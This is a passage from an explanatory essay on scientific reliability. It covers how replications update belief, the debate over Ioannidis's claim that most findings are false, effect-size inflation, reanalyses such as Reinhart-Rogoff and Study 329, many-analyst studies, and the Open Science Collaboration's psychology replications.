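If an independent team repeats a successful study with the same power and threshold, a second success again multiplies the odds that the idea is true by 16, raising them to 256 to 9, a probability of about 97%. Of the 80 true ideas that passed the first time, 64 pass again, but only about two of the 45 false ones do.

If the repeat fails, the odds shrink instead. A test fails 20% of the time when the idea is true and 95% of the time when it is false, so the odds are multiplied by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability falls from 64% to 27%. That is still higher than it was before the first test.

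| Power of each study | After one success | After two successes | After a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 97% | 27% |
| 30% | 40% | 80% | 33% |

At 30% power, a success raises belief less, and a failure lowers it very little, because a study that misses most real effects will usually fail whether or not the idea is true. The table counts any significant repeat as a success. If the second result must also point in the same direction as the first, chance produces a success half as often, and the two-success figures rise to 98% and 89%.

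These calculations assume that everyone knows how many studies took place. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, calculated the probability that a finding is true when at least r of n studies succeed. For ten studies with 80% power and prior odds of 1 to 10, the probability is about 20% if we know only that at least one succeeded, because ten tests of a false idea have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. The probability rises to 90% if we know that at least three succeeded. With 20% power, at least three successes in ten give 74%, and with fifty studies it takes at least six successes to pass 70%.

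The number of successful studies needed also depends on the prior. At prior odds of 1 to 10,000, which are realistic in a genetic search, three successes in ten studies leave the probability that a link is real below 1%, even at 80% power. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links that had been studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

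### Repeats that share a bias

Moonesinghe and colleagues assumed that nobody reports selectively or manipulates an analysis. Ioannidis's earlier model included such bias as u, the proportion of analyses that would otherwise be negative but are reported as positive. If u is 0.2, the true ideas among the 1,000 produce 84 positive findings instead of 80. The false ones produce 216 instead of 45, because bias turns a fifth of the 855 correct negatives into positives. Only 84 of the 300 positive findings, or 28%, are then right.

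The value of a second success depends on where the bias comes from. Suppose that the assistant who scores the word lists knows which students walked, and that this flaw alone produces a significant result for 200 of the 1,000 ideas (20 true and 180 false). If the second team copies the scoring procedure, those 200 pass again. Among the other 800, about 51 true ideas and two false ones pass both times. About 71 of the 253 ideas that pass twice are therefore true, which is still 28%.

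| Second study, if successful | Probability that the idea is true |
|---|---|
| No second study | 28% |
| Has the same bias | 28% |
| Has an unrelated bias of the same size | 58% |
| Has no bias | 86% |

Further successes from repeats with the same flaw lower the probability that the effect is real, to 14% after ten in a row. At 80% power, studies of a real effect would fail about two times in ten, so an unbroken run of successes is mostly a sign of the flaw. One clean study is therefore better evidence than nine copies of a biased one. Similarly, further rounds of mixing could not expose the error in the thermometer that always read 2° too high.

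Making the study larger does not help much either. In a reply to critics, Ioannidis (2007) showed that even with no random error, the probability cannot exceed 1 − u/(R + u), which is 36% when u is 0.2 and the prior is 10%.

### Why the first estimate is usually too large

A real effect can still be smaller than the first study's estimate. As in the earlier example of 20 laboratories, a small study's estimate of a small effect reaches significance only if it is too large. If walking truly adds 1.12 words, the psychologist's study has about 20% power, and significant estimates average about 2.5 words, or 2.2 times the true effect.

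Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It can occur without misconduct, and even when a method's estimates are right on average, because readers pay attention only to the statistically significant results. The exaggeration shrinks as statistical power rises. At 80% power, significant estimates are on average only about an eighth too large.

van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, measured the problem in medicine. They took the main result of 23,747 randomised trials from the database of Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. For each they calculated a z-value, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Random error alone would give these values a variance of 1. The actual values are more spread out, and the excess reveals how large the true effects are relative to the noise,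 although nobody can observe the true effect in any single trial.

The median trial had a power of 13%, and about 88% of trials had less than 80%. A trial may have 80% power to detect the benefit doctors hoped for but much less to detect the smaller benefit the treatment really has, so van Zwet and colleagues do not conclude that the researchers planned badly.

If a trial with that median power reaches significance, it will exaggerate the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. But nobody knows a trial's true power. A trial that has just reached significance typically exaggerates the effect by a factor of about 1.7, because trials with larger true effects are more likely to reach significance. The researchers recommend shrinking each estimate towards zero to compensate. This treats a new trial as a random draw from the database, which a doctor with good reasons to expect an unusually effective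 drug might not accept.

Original studies do not always inflate effect sizes. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* compared well-known clinical studies with their replications and found no evidence of inflation. The original and replication effects were about the same size on average, a pattern that high power in the original studies would produce. In SCORE, by contrast, effects tended to be smaller in the replications.

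### How often a just-significant result repeats

Even if the psychologist's estimate is exactly right, a flawless repeat will fail to reach significance almost half the time. The results of identical repeats would scatter evenly around her estimate, which lies almost on the significance threshold. Micheloud and Held (2020), in *Power Calculations for Replication Studies*, credit the statistician Steven Goodman with warning in 1992 that a repeat of the same size may be badly underpowered even when the first estimate is correct.

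Barely significant estimates are usually too large, so the real chance of a successful repeat is lower than half. van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, calculated this chance from 45,955 studies in the Cochrane database, counting a repeat as successful if it was significant in the same direction as the original.

| Original p-value | Chance that an identical repeat succeeds | Chance that the original has the right direction | Sample needed for an 80% chance of success |
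|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29% | 93% | 16 times the original |
| 0.01 | 44% | 98% | 5 times |
| 0.005 | 50% | 99% | 3.6 times |
| 0.001 | 64% | over 99% | 1.9 times |

A trial with a p-value of 0.05 is therefore very likely to be right about whether a treatment helps or harms, but an exact repeat will probably not reach significance. The US Food and Drug Administration typically wants two significant trials before it approves a drug, so a company that reran a just-significant trial would fail to meet this standard more often than not, even if the drug works.

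The chances are lower still in three sets of experiments outside medicine. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimate that the chance of repeating a result with a p-value of 0.05 is 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in a set of social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. They checked their method against 70 replications by other researchers. Its forecasts were slightly more accurate than those of prediction markets in which academics had bet on the outcomes, although it used little more than the original test statistics. For economics studies with larger samples, their estimates were higher, at 34% for randomised trials and 43% to 50% for quasi-experimental studies, which use observational data.

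Vu and Faridani attribute these low figures to small true effects and low power. Publication bias does not explain them, because journals that select on the p-value treat all results with a p-value of 0.05 alike. This selection changes how many such results get published, but not the mix of large and small true effects behind them.

They also calculated how a repeat with the original sample size should change belief. They call an effect "near-null" if such a repeat would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it in the right direction. In experimental economics, a result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% probability of being near-null. A successful repeat cuts this to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%. In the social science experiments, the probability starts at 76% and moves to 21% after a success or 82% after a failure. In both fields, a successful repeat is informative, but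 a single failure at the original sample size hardly changes belief, much as in the 30% power example.

### The dispute over Ioannidis's argument

Ioannidis's formula does not by itself show that most findings are false. For that he had to assume a prior, a power and a level of bias for each kind of research. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature*, recalculated his examples without the bias. Some of them are:

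| Type of research | Prior | Assumed bias (u) | Probability true, with bias | Probability true, without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run randomised trial with adequate power | 50% | 0.10 | 85% | 94% |
| Meta-analysis of good trials | 67% | 0.30 | 85% | 97% |
| Meta-analysis of small, inconclusive studies | 25% | 0.40 | 41% | 84% |
| Exploratory epidemiology with adequate power | 9% | 0.30 | 20% | 62% |
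| Search through thousands of candidates, low power | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

When bias is included, only study types that began at 50% or more end above 50%. Goodman and Greenland therefore argued that Ioannidis's conclusion mostly reflected his assumptions. He assumed that most hypotheses are false, then used a model in which hardly any study could provide strong evidence.

They blamed two features of the model. One is that it treats all significant results alike, so at 80% power no p-value, however small, can multiply the odds by more than 16. In their own calculation, a p-value of exactly 0.001 multiplies the odds by 99, which would raise an idea's probability from 10% to 92%. The same calculation lowers the estimate for the psychologist, whose result is one of the weakest that counts as significant. A p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds by only 2.7, which raises the same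 idea from 10% to 23%, not to the 64% that the model gives as an average over all significant results.

The other feature is the bias term, which covers everything from fraud to a change of emphasis. Goodman and Greenland imagine a trial of a heart drug that has no significant effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but clearly improves heart function (p = 0.001). Ioannidis's model applies the same penalty whether researchers invent a survival benefit or simply give more prominence to the improvement in heart function, which may be real. Even a bias of 0.10, which Ioannidis described as little bias, cuts the multiplier from 16 to 5.7.

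Ioannidis replied that his formulas work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. He considered bias too well documented to leave out, and maintained that even if it were left out, most findings that don't come from large trials would probably be false. That claim depends on the priors, which neither side had measured.

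They also disagreed about Ioannidis's claim that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams compete. Goodman and Greenland objected that he had calculated the probability that a finding is true for a reader who knows only that at least one of many studies succeeded. At 80% power and prior odds of 1 to 10, that probability is about 20% for ten studies, but a finding from a single significant study, taken alone, still has a 62% probability of being true. Ioannidis answered that competing teams may publicise their successes and keep quiet about their failures. If they do, readers are in the position he described, but because of the hidden failures rather than the number of teams.

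Jager and Leek (2013) tried to replace the assumptions with data in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*. They collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of four leading medical journals and one epidemiological journal. Significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when there is no effect, whereas real effects produce mostly very small ones. They used this difference to estimate that 14% of the significant results were false.

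This method assumes that researchers calculate and report their p-values honestly. If they run 20 tests and publish only the smallest p-value, false findings look like real ones. Jager and Leek simulated this practice and found that it makes their method underestimate the share of findings that are false. Ioannidis called their estimate false in the title of his response. After the published discussion, Leek wrote in *Is most science false?* (2013) that most research probably isn't false, but that the answer depends on the field and on what people mean by "false" and "most".

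A later attempt avoided some of these difficulties. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, looked only at clinical trials and estimated the largest share of significant results that could be false given the data. This limit depends on the share of all tests, published or not, that come out significant. If 30% do, at most about 12% of the significant results can be false. After correcting for selective publication, they estimated a maximum of 13%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 21%. They also found clear signs that publication bias had inflated the effect sizes.

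The two sides hardly differ on good clinical trials. Ioannidis's 85% implies that 15% of positive findings are false, which is close to both later estimates. They disagree about exploratory research. Jager and Leek put the false share in the epidemiological journal at 11%, while Ioannidis's example for exploratory epidemiology implies 80%. Researchers with observational data usually have more analyses to choose from, so a method that cannot detect selective analysis is probably least reliable there. But the 80% depends on assuming a prior of 9% and a bias of 0.30, and nobody has shown that these values are typical. Goodman and Greenland called the claim about most research "as yet unproven", and that still seems right.

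Part of the disagreement comes from sorting findings into true and false. Gelman (2017), in *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false*, objects that statistical claims are only loosely connected to the scientific hypotheses they are supposed to test. In van Zwet and Goodman's model of the Cochrane trials, no treatment has an effect of exactly zero, so no positive finding is false in Ioannidis's sense. The estimate from a just-significant trial in that database usually has the right direction but the wrong size. This is reassuring to a doctor choosing between a drug and nothing, but less so to one weighing a modest benefit against serious side effects.

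## Analysing the same data again

Anyone who draws conclusions from the psychologist's p-value of 0.048 assumes that she calculated it correctly and that an equally careful colleague would have analysed her spreadsheet in much the same way. A colleague with the spreadsheet can test both assumptions without recruiting any students.

### What a reanalyst needs

To reproduce the walking result, the colleague needs the data, the code that turned them into 22, 20 and 0.048, and a record of any decisions that aren't clear from the code. The spreadsheet may label the groups 1 and 2 without showing which one walked. The psychologist may report excluding students who ignored the instructions without saying whether six minutes of walking counted as ignoring them. Without the code, the colleague has to rewrite it from a paragraph in the paper, and if her numbers then differ from the published ones,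 the mistake could be hers.

Most attempts fail at the first requirement. In SCORE, Miske and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and found them for only 24%. They ran reproduction tests on 143 papers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the results, which depended heavily on what the original researchers had shared:

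| What the reanalysts had | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Original data and code | 91% | 77% |
| A dataset they had to rebuild from public sources | 38% | 11% |
| All 143 papers | 74% | 54% |

The 74% may be too high for the literature as a whole, because researchers who share their files may also be more careful with them. But a failed reproduction does not prove that the published number is wrong. Reanalysts who rebuilt a dataset from census records, for example, had to work out each step of the data preparation from the paper's description, so their low success rate may be largely due to details the papers left out.

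One experiment helps to separate the effect of sharing code from the effect of careful work. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to reproduce the same study of immigration and attitudes to social policy. They randomly gave some teams the original code and the others only a description of the methods and results. The teams with the code matched 77% of the numbers to the second decimal place, compared with 48% for the teams without it. Every team worked on the same study, so the care its authors had taken cannot explain the difference. Even the teams with the code failed to match almost a quarter of the numbers, because of mistakes and small differences in procedure.

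Economists and political scientists shared data more often than other researchers in SCORE, and more of their results could be reproduced. Many journals have since started to require data and code, and some check that the code gives the published results, so results in recent papers may be reproducible more often than those in SCORE.

### Public debt and economic growth

In 2010 economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth collapses in rich countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. *Growth in a Time of Debt* grouped the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 countries by level of debt and averaged growth in each group. Politicians who wanted to cut public spending cited the paper widely. It was the only evidence on how high debt affects growth cited in US congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the House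 of Representatives passed.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried repeatedly to reproduce the averages and could not. His professors at first assumed that he had made a mistake, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had put their debt and growth figures on a website, but without saying exactly which years, data series and methods they had used. When Herndon asked for their working spreadsheet in April 2013, they sent it. With its help Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, came close to the published averages and then corrected them:

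| Public debt as a share of GDP | Average growth, published | Average growth, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

Herndon and his professors traced the false collapse in growth to three causes. Reinhart and Rogoff had omitted some early post-war, high-debt years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Their spreadsheet formula skipped the first five countries in the alphabet, which removed Belgium from the high-debt group. Reinhart and Rogoff had also averaged the years within each country before averaging the countries, so New Zealand's one remaining high-debt year, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 years of British growth.

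The missing years lowered the average much more than the spreadsheet error did, although the World Economic Forum's guide attributed the −0.1% to the spreadsheet error, as many people still do. Correcting the formula alone would have raised the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. New Zealand's growth rates in its four omitted years were 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%. Restoring them changes the country's average from −7.6% to 2.6%. Because only seven countries remained in the high-debt group, this raises the group's average by about 1.5 points.

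How to average the data is a matter of judgement. Counting every year equally gives the most weight to countries that stayed in debt for decades, and 19 consecutive years in Britain are hardly 19 independent tests. The choice makes little difference once the missing data are restored, because counting countries equally gives about 1.9% and counting years equally gives 2.2%.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error. They attributed the missing years to gaps in their data at the time, and defended their averaging. They pointed out that the corrected figures still show growth about one percentage point lower above 90% than just below it. According to the New Statesman's *Reinhart and Rogoff*, they also said they had claimed only an "association". The corrected figures still show an association, but not the sudden collapse at 90% that had made the paper useful to advocates of spending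 cuts.

### Study 329

The second case is a medical trial whose published analysis departed from its plan. Study 329, sponsored by the drug company SmithKline Beecham (now GlaxoSmithKline), randomly assigned 275 depressed adolescents to receive the antidepressant paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. The 2001 report presented paroxetine as safe and effective. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company for fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

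In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published a new analysis of the trial as part of the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials initiative. Using the outcomes specified in the trial's protocol, they found no significant benefit from either drug. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo (p = 0.20). Fraguas (2016) points out in *Reanálisis del estudio 329* that the original claim of effectiveness relied on four outcomes that were not in the protocol. Rerunning the published analysis of those four outcomes would probably have reproduced the published result.

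The evidence on safety changed because the reanalysts went back to the forms on which doctors had recorded each patient's progress, which they obtained for 34% of the participants. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the original researchers had filed some events under "mood lability" that the reanalysts considered signs of suicidality. A spreadsheet containing only the original categories would have hidden this. The reanalysts concluded that paroxetine had increased serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. MDedge's *paroxetine found neither safe nor effective adolescent depression* reports that Le Noury and colleagues called on regulators to make companies release trial data and protocols.

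Reanalyses of this kind are rare. In 2014 Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues searched the medical literature for reanalyses of randomised trials and found only 37, five of them by entirely independent researchers. Thirteen of the 37 (35%) led to a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat. In nine of these, the new conclusion was that doctors should treat more patients, in three that they should treat different patients, and in one that they should treat fewer.

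The 35% is not an estimate of how often reanalysis would change a trial's conclusions, because researchers have more reason to reanalyse a trial they already doubt and to publish a reanalysis that finds something new. Most of the 37 reanalyses also involved at least one of the original authors, who may have wanted to find further uses for a treatment. Study 329 is unusual because outsiders reanalysed it and had the protocol to compare with the published paper.

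### How defensible choices multiply

Even a result that is free of errors may not be robust. *How to Produce, Identify, and Motivate Robust Psychological Science* lists some common choices that analysts face, such as whether to exclude extreme scores, transform a skewed variable or adjust for other characteristics of the participants. The walking experiment is about as simple as a study can be, but it still involves several choices:

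| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt words | Count them; don't count them | 2 |
| The student who walked for only six minutes | Keep; drop | 2 |
| Age | Ignore it; adjust for it | 2 |
| Extreme scores | Keep all; drop those more than 3 standard deviations from the average; drop those more than 2 away | 3 |
| Scale | Number of words; its logarithm | 2 |

These can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 ways. Five more yes-or-no decisions would make 1,536.

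A single decision can change the conclusion. Suppose the student who walked for six minutes recalled 30 words. Excluding that student lowers the walkers' average from 22 to 21.8 and raises the p-value from 0.048 to 0.068. The estimated benefit hardly changes, but the result is no longer statistically significant.

If the 48 analyses were independent tests of a treatment with no effect, at least one would reach significance 91% of the time. Because they all use the same 100 students, their results tend to be correlated, and the true figure is much lower. It is still above 5%, so even these few choices make p-hacking possible.

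In a multiverse analysis, one team runs every reasonable combination of analytic choices and reports all the results. Readers can then see whether the finding appears throughout or only when the analyst drops a certain group or adjusts for age. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski used a closely related method to study teenagers' use of digital technology, drawing on three surveys in which earlier researchers had found both alarming and reassuring results. One survey allowed about 600 million defensible analyses, so they ran a sample. Across the three surveys, technology use was associated with slightly lower well-being, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation.

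A multiverse analysis includes only the choices its researchers think of, and it counts each combination equally even if some are better than others. An alternative is to give the data to many analysts and let each choose the analysis they think is best.

### Many analysts and one dataset

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and colleagues published the best-known project of this kind, *Many analysts, one data set*. They asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The teams gave their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means skin tone makes no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for players with dark skin. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31.

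The 29 teams adjusted for 21 combinations of other variables, such as a player's position or league. The teams' expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of the quality of their work each explained little of the disagreement. But the teams agreed more than the count of 20 to nine suggests, because almost every estimate was above 1 and the largest were among the least precise.

Analysing brain scans takes many more steps, because researchers have to correct for head movement, align different people's brains and smooth the images before they can test a hypothesis. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles, along with nine hypotheses about which brain regions would respond. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant response, and for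 three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended on which team wrote the paper.

Here too the yes-or-no answers exaggerated the disagreement. Teams often had very similar maps of brain activity midway through their analyses, then gave different answers because they had set different thresholds or drawn a region's boundaries differently. When the project's leaders combined the maps statistically, they found clear agreement on several active regions.

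Two teams with the same estimate may disagree about whether the data could answer the question at all. Comparing only their estimates would miss this, so *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* offers an 18-item questionnaire on how suitable the analysts think the study's design is and how strong they find the evidence.

### One hundred published claims

Projects like these may have chosen datasets that leave unusual room for disagreement. To examine ordinary papers, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* used a random sample of 100 studies from SCORE. At least five researchers independently reanalysed each one. They received the original paper, its data and one claim for which the paper had reported a statistically significant result, and tested the claim as they thought best. Other researchers checked that the methods were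 acceptable. SCORE had already removed any paper whose published analysis failed to reproduce, so clerical errors in the originals should explain little of the disagreement.

Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite effect. The estimates agreed less well, with only 34% falling within 0.05 standard deviations (0.05 d) of the original. In the walking experiment, that tolerance is a quarter of a word, so a reanalyst would have to find a benefit of between 1.75 and 2.25 words. This is a strict test, because chance alone typically moves the difference in that study by a whole word. With a tolerance four times as wide (0.2 d, or one word in the walking experiment), 57% agreed.

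All the reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed with it for 80. If every reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, all five reanalyses would agree for only about 22% of claims. The disagreement was therefore concentrated in some of the claims. With 20 analysts per study, fewer claims would probably have had unanimous agreement.

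Most of the change was towards smaller effects. The average effect size fell from 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. One likely reason is a version of the winner's curse. All the original claims were statistically significant, and if researchers tended to publish whichever defensible analysis gave the strongest result, other analyses of the same data would usually give weaker ones. Aczel and colleagues also acknowledge that the reanalysts may have been biased towards smaller effects.

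Reanalysts agreed unanimously on nearly half of the experimental claims but on fewer than a third of the observational ones, as one would expect if random assignment leaves analysts with fewer decisions about what to adjust for. Larger samples did not produce more agreement. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but analysts still have to decide whether to adjust for variables such as age.

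The design may have biased the results in either direction. The reanalysts could read the original paper, which may have led some to copy its methods. Others may have looked for something different because scientists get more credit for new results than for agreement. About five analyses per study are also too few to show the full range of answers each dataset allows.

### Whether vague questions are to blame

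Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl objected in 2021 that the teams analysing the football data had disagreed mainly because they were answering different questions. "Are referees more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin?" could be about whether such players receive more red cards overall, or about whether a referee treats two players differently when they play in the same position and behave in the same way. Analysts should adjust for position to answer the second question, but perhaps not to answer the first. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with one precisely defined question, and used causal reasoning to decide what to adjust for, the results varied only within a narrow range.

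Their objection explains much of the spread in the football project, but it applies less easily to the 100 claims. Aczel and colleagues dropped papers whose claims were too ambiguous to link to a single statistical result. They stated the direction of each effect and gave analysts the original paper for context. When they compared effect sizes, they also specified which data or measure to use if the paper reported more than one relevant result. Two thirds of the estimates still fell outside the narrow tolerance.

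The claims were still far from precise, however. One was that earlier violent conflict between countries increases the "salience of the proliferation threat". An analyst would have to decide how to measure salience and how far back to look for conflict. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test how much of the disagreement came from vagueness.

In a 2025 economics project, Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues separated these sources more directly by having 146 teams estimate the effect of a US immigration policy on employment three times, with tighter instructions each time. At first the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. This range widened to 4.0 points when every team was told to use the same research design, largely because some teams did not follow the design correctly. It narrowed to 2.4 points when the teams were given already cleaned data. Vague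 questions are therefore only part of the problem. Analysts also make many small decisions while preparing data, and papers seldom describe these in full.

When a claim is vague, reanalysts can disagree even if all of their statistics are sound. Their disagreement shows that the claim is compatible with several different quantities, and a reader who wants to rely on it needs to know which one the original study estimated.

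### Errors that remain in the data

Reanalysis cannot correct an unlucky sample, so many analysts could agree on a benefit that came from chance differences between the two groups. Adjusting for an earlier memory test would help, but only if the psychologist had given one.

A poor measure is just as hard to detect. If the word list mainly measures how hard students try, every analysis will treat effort as memory. Whether a reanalyst can find a biased scorer depends on which records the psychologist kept. If an assistant counted the walkers' misspelled words as correct, the final scores alone would not show it, but the students' handwritten lists would, as the patients' forms did in Study 329. Invented data sometimes contain patterns that expose the fraud, but carefully invented data could also pass every reanalysis.

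Reanalysis also cannot supply information that the study was not designed to collect. Herndon and colleagues followed Reinhart and Rogoff in assuming that debt affects growth. But a recession reduces tax revenue and increases public spending, so slow growth also causes debt. Correcting the averages does not separate the effect of debt on growth from the effect of growth on debt.

A replication that copies the original analysis doesn't test whether the result is robust to other methods of analysis. Aczel and colleagues suggest combining replication with robustness checks. If one method finds an effect in every new sample and another never does, the effect depends on the method, and researchers can ask why. If the methods succeed and fail at random from one sample to the next, the differences between them are probably noise. Few studies have undergone both checks, and passing one is a poor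 guide to passing the other. According to the Center for Open Science, Abatayo and colleagues found only weak relationships between the different checks across SCORE.

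## Repeating studies with new data in psychology and the social sciences

To find out whether the psychologist's walkers simply happened to have better memories, researchers have to decide which result to test, how closely to copy her procedure and how many people to include, and then recruit new students. Psychologists and social scientists have now repeated hundreds of published studies in this way. In about half of the well-powered attempts, they found a significant effect in the original direction, and the effects averaged about half the size first reported.

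### How researchers build a direct replication

A paper often contains several experiments and dozens of statistical results. If replicators pick whichever result looks weakest, their success rate will mostly reflect their own choice. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the 270 contributors to the Open Science Collaboration therefore repeated the last experiment in each article by default, because they thought the first was more often a preliminary demonstration. Before collecting data, they chose one key result that a single statistical test could express, and they usually deferred to the original authors if those authors preferred a different result.

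Next, the replicators ask the original researchers for their materials. The walking paper might say that students "walked for ten minutes" without mentioning whether they walked alone, outdoors or on a treadmill. Even with complete materials, copying the study exactly can be a mistake. A team in Japan, for example, would have to replace the English word list with Japanese words that are about as familiar. SCORE told its replicators to aim for a "good faith" test of the claim, which could mean repeating the procedure as it stood or adapting it to a new context.

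Replicators usually recruit enough people to detect an effect as large as the original estimate, but first estimates are usually too large, so these samples are often too small. For the walking experiment, 90% power to detect a 2-word benefit takes about 130 students in each group. If the true benefit is 1 word, the same sample has only about 36% power. Reaching 80% power would then take about 390 students in each group, almost eight times the original sample.

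Finally, other researchers review the plan. In SCORE, an independent editor sent each design to reviewers, including at least one of the original authors if any agreed to take part. The team then publicly registered the approved design and analysis before starting. Review lets critics object before anyone knows the result, and registration makes it hard for replicators to choose their analysis afterwards.

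### One hundred psychology studies

The Open Science Collaboration took its studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. The issues contained 488 articles, and the organisers made 158 available for replication. Teams completed 100 replications by the deadline. Many of the articles that nobody took on required macaques, people with autism or brain scanners, so the 100 studies were cheaper and easier to repeat than psychology studies as a whole.

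Of the original results, 97 were positive. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately estimated, about 89 replications should have found a significant effect. Only 35 (36%) did. The mean effect size fell from r = 0.40 to r = 0.20, and 83% of the replications gave a weaker effect than the original.

The strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the expertise of either team. Replications succeeded in 20 of 32 cases when the original p-value was below 0.001, but in 2 of 11 when it was above 0.04. Half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated (21 of 42), compared with a quarter in social psychology (14 of 55). Part of this gap is probably because cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under several conditions, which gives more statistical power with the same number of people. The original effects in social psychology were also weaker.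 Interactions, such as a finding that walking helps older students more than younger ones, replicated in 8 of 37 cases, compared with 23 of 49 for simpler effects.

The collaboration said it had not established any of the 100 findings as true or false.

### Whether the repeats were faithful

Gilbert, King and two colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* that even the gloomy average was unjustified, because many replications had departed too far from the originals. In one original study, Israelis imagined the consequences of military service, but in its replication Americans imagined those of a honeymoon. In another, students who commuted to campus chose between flats at different distances from it, but the replication used students who did not commute.

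The critics used data from Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same set of studies, to estimate how many replications would fail because of such differences alone. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the "original" and found that other laboratories' results fell within its 95% confidence interval only 65.5% of the time. By this estimate, about 34 of 100 replications would fail even if every original effect were real.

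They also suspected that the departures had made the replications more likely to fail. Before each replication, the collaboration had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the plan, and 69% did. Endorsed replications succeeded 59.7% of the time, and the rest 15.4%.

Forty-four members of the collaboration answered the critics in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). The critics had listed six examples of unfaithful replications. According to the reply, the original authors had recommended or endorsed the changes in three of them, and a fourth replication had succeeded.

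Gilbert and colleagues made a common mistake about confidence intervals. They assumed that if sampling error were the only source of variation, 95% of replications would land inside the original study's 95% interval. That would be true only if the replication had an infinite sample, because a real replication has its own sampling error. If both studies are the same size and estimate the same effect, the difference between their estimates varies √2 times as much as either estimate alone, and one falls inside the other's interval about 83% of the time. The collaboration had counted how often the original estimate fell inside the replication's interval. For its mixture of sample sizes, it expected 78.5% and found 47.4%. Gilbert and colleagues described that figure as the share of replications inside the original's interval, which is a different quantity. Lakens (2016), in a blog post on the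 exchange, called the number "basically impossible to interpret" and thought the collaboration had probably been wrong to use it.

The reply is most convincing when it considers whether replications found larger or smaller effects than the originals. If laboratories differ at random, replications should find larger effects about as often as smaller ones. In the critics' own calculation from Many Labs, roughly half of the "failures" were replications with larger effects. In the collaboration's data, only 5% of replications found a clearly larger effect than the original. Inflated original estimates can explain this imbalance, but random differences between laboratories cannot.

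Authors may have withheld endorsement because they saw a flaw in the plan or because they had less confidence in their own finding, so the endorsement figures could be read in two ways. The unendorsed group also included 18 authors who had not responded and only 11 who had raised concerns. Anderson and colleagues suggested revising the disputed plans until the original authors approved them, then running the studies again.

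*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested whether poor fidelity to the original studies explained failed replications. The team took ten studies whose original authors had expressed concerns about the replication plans beforehand, put revised plans through formal peer review, and ran both the old and revised versions in several laboratories. The median effect was r = 0.04 with the old plans and r = 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Poor fidelity therefore explains little of the failure in these ten cases, even though they were among the most likely places to find it.

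Neither side ended up defending an extreme position. Anderson and colleagues wrote that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, but that neither was yet warranted. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert, King and colleagues said they were "delighted" to hear that the project gave no grounds for pessimism, though Anderson and colleagues had also said that optimism was not yet warranted.

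### Twenty-one experiments from *Nature* and *Science*

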